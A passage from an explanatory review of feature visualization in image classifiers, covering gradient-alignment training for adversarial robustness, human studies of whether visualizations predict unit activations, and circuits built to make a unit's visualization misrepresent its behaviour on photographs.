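No dataset contains correct target gradients, so they tried several substitutes. Three of them point from the current image toward a representative of the target class, which is either one arbitrary training image, the average of the class or the nearest image from a limited sample. The fourth comes from a diffusion model and subtracts the score for images in general from the score for images of the class:

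∇log p(y|x) = ∇log p(x|y) − ∇log p(x)

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The attacks can change each image by either an L2 norm of up to 0.5 overall or up to 8 brightness steps per color value.

| Training | No attack | L2 attack | Attack on each color value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient toward one training image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
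| Gradient toward the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradient toward the nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Gradient from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, each color value | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Every version of gradient training made the network far more robust than standard training. Following the new gradients also produced visible features of the target class. When Ganz and colleagues increased λ, the changes looked more like the target classes and robustness rose.

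The diffusion-based method did better than adversarial training in some settings. On STL, which has only 5,000 labeled training images, it reached 65.96% accuracy under the L2 attack, compared with about 46% for adversarial training. A vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR10 reached 61.02% with the diffusion-based method and about 43% with adversarial training. The diffusion model may have supplied information about natural images that adversarial training lacked, so these comparisons are not entirely fair.

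Adding the gradient term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, also raised accuracy, from 43.54% to 45.78% under the attack used in training and from 57.41% to 62.66% under the L2 attack.

The experiment does not fully isolate readability as the cause of robustness. If a classifier's class score were −½‖x − r‖², which measures how close x is to a fixed image r, its gradient would point from x toward r. Training gradients to point toward one image or a class average therefore encourages the network to compare each input with a template, and this could make it robust even if people found the gradient hard to interpret.

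*Persistent Classification* (2024) uses a target that is easier to measure. It projects the gradient onto principal components of the training images, compares the projection's length with the full gradient's, and adds the ratio to the training loss. In one example, a network's gradient turns a handwritten 2 into a 3, but according to the paper, visual evidence of alignment is often subjective.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, extended the question to full-size ImageNet photographs, using the vision transformer Swin. They noted that robust networks have much smaller loss gradients than standard ones. For one version of Swin, the average sum of absolute derivatives was 3,892 after standard training and 37 after adversarial training. They also found that gradients concentrate on the edges in a photograph for robust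 networks and on flat areas for standard ones.

They tested these two properties separately. One network had a penalty on the size of its loss gradient. Another had a penalty that encouraged its class-score gradients to match the edges of the photograph, without directly limiting their size. Neither network trained on adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4 brightness steps per color value, and the correlation between gradient strength and edge strength at each pixel.

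| Training | No attack | Attack | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 |
| Edge alignment | 76.80% | 35.02% | 0.61 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | 0.56 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.12% | 0.56 |

The gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robustness of adversarial training with about 60% of the computation. Earlier attempts had been less successful, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the problem to ReLU units, whose derivative jumps at zero. With the same penalty, a ResNet-50 reached 6.82% accuracy under attack with ReLU units and 30.00% with GeLU units, a smooth alternative. In adversarial training, the choice of unit changed accuracy by only about one percentage point.

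Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues see the edge experiment as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. It is at least evidence that changing the gradient's direction can help, although the training may also have made the gradient smaller. However, the edge-trained network had the highest correlation with edges but was much less robust than the other two nonstandard networks, so robustness must depend on more than where the gradient is strong.

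## Do images from robust networks show what ordinary networks detect?

A clear image from a robust network shows something that the robust network responds to. Researchers often want to know which features an ordinary network detects in photographs, and they may also ask what can activate it at all, including patterns that no photograph contains. The answers can differ from what the robust network responds to, and from each other, because adversarial training changes a network's features and gradient ascent can produce images unlike natural ones.

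### How much does adversarial training change a network?

Accuracy gives a rough indication of how closely a robust network's features match an ordinary network's. Adversarial training caused about 18 more errors per 100 ImageNet photographs in the ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues tested in 2019, but only about 7 more in the Swin network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested in 2024. These gaps are not directly comparable, because the networks and the attacks differed. Equal accuracy also does not guarantee the same features, since one of Aggarwal and colleagues' adversarially trained networks was as accurate as the standard one but had much more readable gradients.

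Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to impose a human prior on a network's features. People ignore tiny changes to pixels, and training a network to ignore them too encourages it to use features more like ours. Adversarial training thus builds human expectations into the network itself, instead of into the image as regularization during visualization does. An unconstrained image from a robust network can therefore accurately show what that network detects and still be a poor guide to what a standard network detects.

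Robust and ordinary networks have something in common, since Feather and colleagues and Santurkar and colleagues showed that other networks often recognize images made with robust ones. But those networks could be responding to faint patterns in the images as well as to the visible objects.

Comparing individual units is harder because unit 12 may respond to stripes in one network and to fur in another trained separately. An image of stripes from a robust unit can at most suggest a feature to look for in the standard network. A researcher could show the image to the standard network and find the units that respond most, then compare their responses to photographs with and without stripes. The photographs are necessary because a standard unit might respond to something in the optimized image other than the stripes.

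### Is the noise an artifact or evidence?

Many researchers treat the noise as an artifact to remove. Photographs do not contain such patterns at full strength, so a unit's response to them may seem irrelevant to its normal function. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) describes repetitive patterns and visual artifacts as faults of current visualization methods. It uses distribution matching to make images that are easier to understand, and reports improvements on several network architectures.

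Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also used a constrained method, the one from *Feature Visualization*, to visualize directions for six concepts, including "boat" and "horse". They found the images consistent with the dataset photographs that best matched each direction. This agreement is better evidence of faithfulness than clarity alone, since a strong image prior can make almost any image clear.

Engstrom and colleagues, like Ilyas and colleagues, worry that regularization may hide useful features the network has learned. They also cite earlier research that found that explanations designed for visual appeal often had little to do with the data or the model.

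Both views can be right, for example for a linear unit whose weights are the sum of a smooth pattern of length 1 and a perpendicular static pattern of length 5. If the amount of the smooth pattern varies by about 1 across photographs and the amount of static by about 0.01, the smooth pattern changes the activation by about 1 × 1 = 1 and the static by about 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. If the two vary independently, static accounts for only 0.25% of the variance in the unit's activation on photographs. But it accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the squared length of the gradient, so activation maximization would produce mostly static.

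If photographs instead varied by 0.2 along the static pattern, the two patterns would matter equally, and an image without the static would omit half of what the unit detects. The optimized image looks the same in both cases, so a researcher has to distinguish them by measuring how much photographs vary along the static pattern, or by removing the pattern from photographs and checking whether the activation changes.

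### Can people predict activations from the images?

A visualization should help people predict how a unit will respond to images they have not seen. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with channels of GoogLeNet. Ten participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, then judged which of two new photographs activated the channel more. The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet or synthetic images made with the regularized method from *Feature Visualization*.

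Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%. If we assume that people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of the trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants (72% versus 91%). Experts did no better than other participants, and channels selected for clear visualizations gave only slightly better results than random ones. With one reference image instead of eighteen, accuracy was about 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph.

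Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are meant to describe how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good reason to use the test for that purpose, but a test on photographs cannot measure how well synthetic images show what else could activate the channel.

Synthetic images should have a particular advantage when features usually occur together, such as a dog's eyes and fur. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by covering parts of photographs. For each trial, they took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in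 the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

| Reference images | Correct choice between two photographs (Borowski and colleagues, first experiment) | Correct choice between two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs and other alternatives | 92% | 66% to 67% |
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

The alternatives in the last column included plain photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Each condition had 50 online participants. People did better than chance even without references, probably because they could guess which parts of a photograph matter. Always choosing the copy that left the main object most visible gave the right answer 63% of the time. People shown synthetic images did only a few percentage points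 better than this strategy, and not significantly better than people shown the alternatives.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for units from nine networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50. They collected more than 130,000 responses, covering about 84 random units from each network. To compare the networks fairly, they adjusted the visualization settings for each unit and required the synthetic images to activate it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset.

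Synthetic images from the robust ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from the standard ResNet-50 or any other network tested except GoogLeNet, for which researchers had originally tuned the method. This is direct behavioral evidence that robust training makes visualizations more informative about the network that produced them. The images were still regularized, so the experiment does not measure the benefit for unconstrained images.

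Photographs helped people far more than synthetic images did, even for the robust network. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. The robust network's advantage therefore seems to come more from its synthetic images than from units that are easier to understand. A standard network's units can also respond to photographs in ways people can predict, even if images optimized for those units are hard to interpret.

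The predictions held only for extreme cases. In the main test, the two photographs came from the top and bottom of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs from about the 99th and 1st percentiles, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. They ran this harder test on a standard ResNet-50 and a CLIP version, but not on the robust network.

None of these experiments showed people images from a robust network and asked them to predict the behavior of an ordinary one. That would be the most direct test of whether robust networks can stand in for ordinary ones.

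### Visualizations that do not match a network's behavior

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualization can be completely unrelated to its response to photographs. They first built a small "fooling circuit" into GoogLeNet. Let F be the activation of a unit for feathers and D that of a unit for donuts. A separate classifier outputs E = 1 for a photograph and E = 0 for an image made during feature visualization. The circuit then calculates

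B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is a number larger than either activation can be. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. With k = 100, D = 3 and F = 7, for example, the output is 7 for a photograph and 3 for a synthetic image. The unit detects feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut.

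The classifier correctly distinguished photographs from images produced during the search 99.49% of the time. This was easy because the search starts from random noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph. When Geirhos and colleagues added circuits to every unit in the last layer, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.15% to 68.74%. They could shuffle the visualizations among the units or make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa.

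A second method relies on the fact that optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do, so it needs no classifier. The researchers added filters to a ResNet-50 layer that output zero within the normal range of responses. For example, if a filter's response to photographs never exceeds 15, subtracting 15 before a ReLU gives zero for every photograph. An optimized image that raises the response to 60 produces an output of 45, and gradient ascent then follows the added filter's gradient. All 512 units in the layer produced nearly identical visualizations, while accuracy on photographs did not change.

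These results show that good performance on photographs does not guarantee a meaningful visualization. They do not imply that most visualizations are false, because nothing in ordinary training encourages such deceptive circuits. Srinivas and Fleuret likewise showed that a classifier's gradients can change while its answers stay the same. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that outside auditors should not rely on feature visualization to inspect a network.

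They also looked for a mismatch in an unmodified GoogLeNet. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they calculated rank correlations between the activations that different images produced. We can write their scaled similarity as

s = (r_visualization − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

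r_visualization is the correlation between a visualization and photographs of the same class, r_same is the correlation between photographs within a class, and r_different is the correlation between photographs from different classes. If these were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the similarity would be 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. A similarity of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other.

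The similarity was close to zero in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, so photographs of cats were about as similar to a cat visualization as to photographs of pizzas. It rose only in the last third, and other measures of similarity gave the same result. The visualizations were regularized, so constraints that make an image easier to recognize do not necessarily make the network process it like a photograph.

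Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such visualizations do not explain how a network processes natural images. The experiment supports the somewhat weaker conclusion that, when the similarity is low, researchers need other evidence before treating a visualization as an explanation of how the network processes photographs. A correlation across a whole layer includes many units that may hardly affect the "cat" score, such as units that respond to backgrounds. A visualization could therefore activate the few units that matter for "cat" and still have a low similarity. The same comparison in a robust network would show whether its clearer images also produce layer activations closer to those produced by photographs.

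### What can the most activating image reveal?

Even a perfect search would give only limited information about a unit. Suppose its activation ranges from 0 to 1, and we know which images produce the lowest and highest values. If we guess 0.5 for every other image, we are never off by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no prediction method that uses only these two images and their activations can guarantee a smaller error. Nor can any such method guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

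The reason is that different functions can have the same extremes. Take two units that each look at two pixels with values between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Units f and g both have a minimum of 0 when the pixels are black and a maximum of 1 when they are white. If only the first pixel is white, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. Because the same images minimize and maximize both units, any prediction of this output based only on those images must be wrong by at least 0.4 for one unit.

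Knowing more about the function helps only in special cases. If we know that it is constant, or linear in one variable, its extremes determine it completely. A limit on how steeply the activation can change may also help, if the limit is low enough. For a function of one variable, the proof rules out any guarantee better than the 0.5 guess when the limit is at least twice the average slope between the extremes. Robust networks tend to have smaller gradients than standard ones, but not necessarily small enough to meet such a condition.

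These theorems concern guarantees rather than typical results. A second function with the same extremes always exists, but it may be unlike anything that training on photographs would produce. People in the prediction experiments did much better than chance with strongly activating photographs, so those photographs contain useful information. The early steps of gradient ascent can also reveal more than the final maximum. For the two-pixel units, one small step from gray brightens the pixels in a ratio of 9 to 1 for f and 1 to 9 for g, but this difference disappears once both pixels are white.

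### What a researcher may infer

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore and to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. They also recommend always combining visualizations with other methods, such as dataset photographs. They note that other researchers have found ways to manipulate explanations based on photographs too, so even the combination may not be reliable.

Choosing among several optimized images is also difficult. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied activation maximization to a model that predicts brain activity. For the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, the run with the highest activation did not produce the clearest face. The paper recommends inspecting several runs and selecting a representative image by eye. Selecting by eye may give a better illustration, but it favors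 images that match the researcher's expectations. The paper also warns that optimized images go beyond anything in natural data and may reflect adversarial features of the model.

| Kind of image | What it supports | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizable image from a robust network, without constraints | The robust unit responds strongly to something in the image, and probably to the visible pattern if it recurs from different starting images | Whether any unit in a standard network detects the same feature |
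| Noise from a standard network, without constraints | This pattern can strongly activate the unit | Whether faint versions of the pattern affect the unit's response to photographs |
| Regularized image from a standard network | The unit responds strongly to an image that the constraints favor | Which visible parts cause the response, and what the constraints have hidden or added |
| Photographs that most activate a standard unit | The unit responds strongly to these natural images | Which part of each photograph causes the response, and how the unit behaves at ordinary activations |
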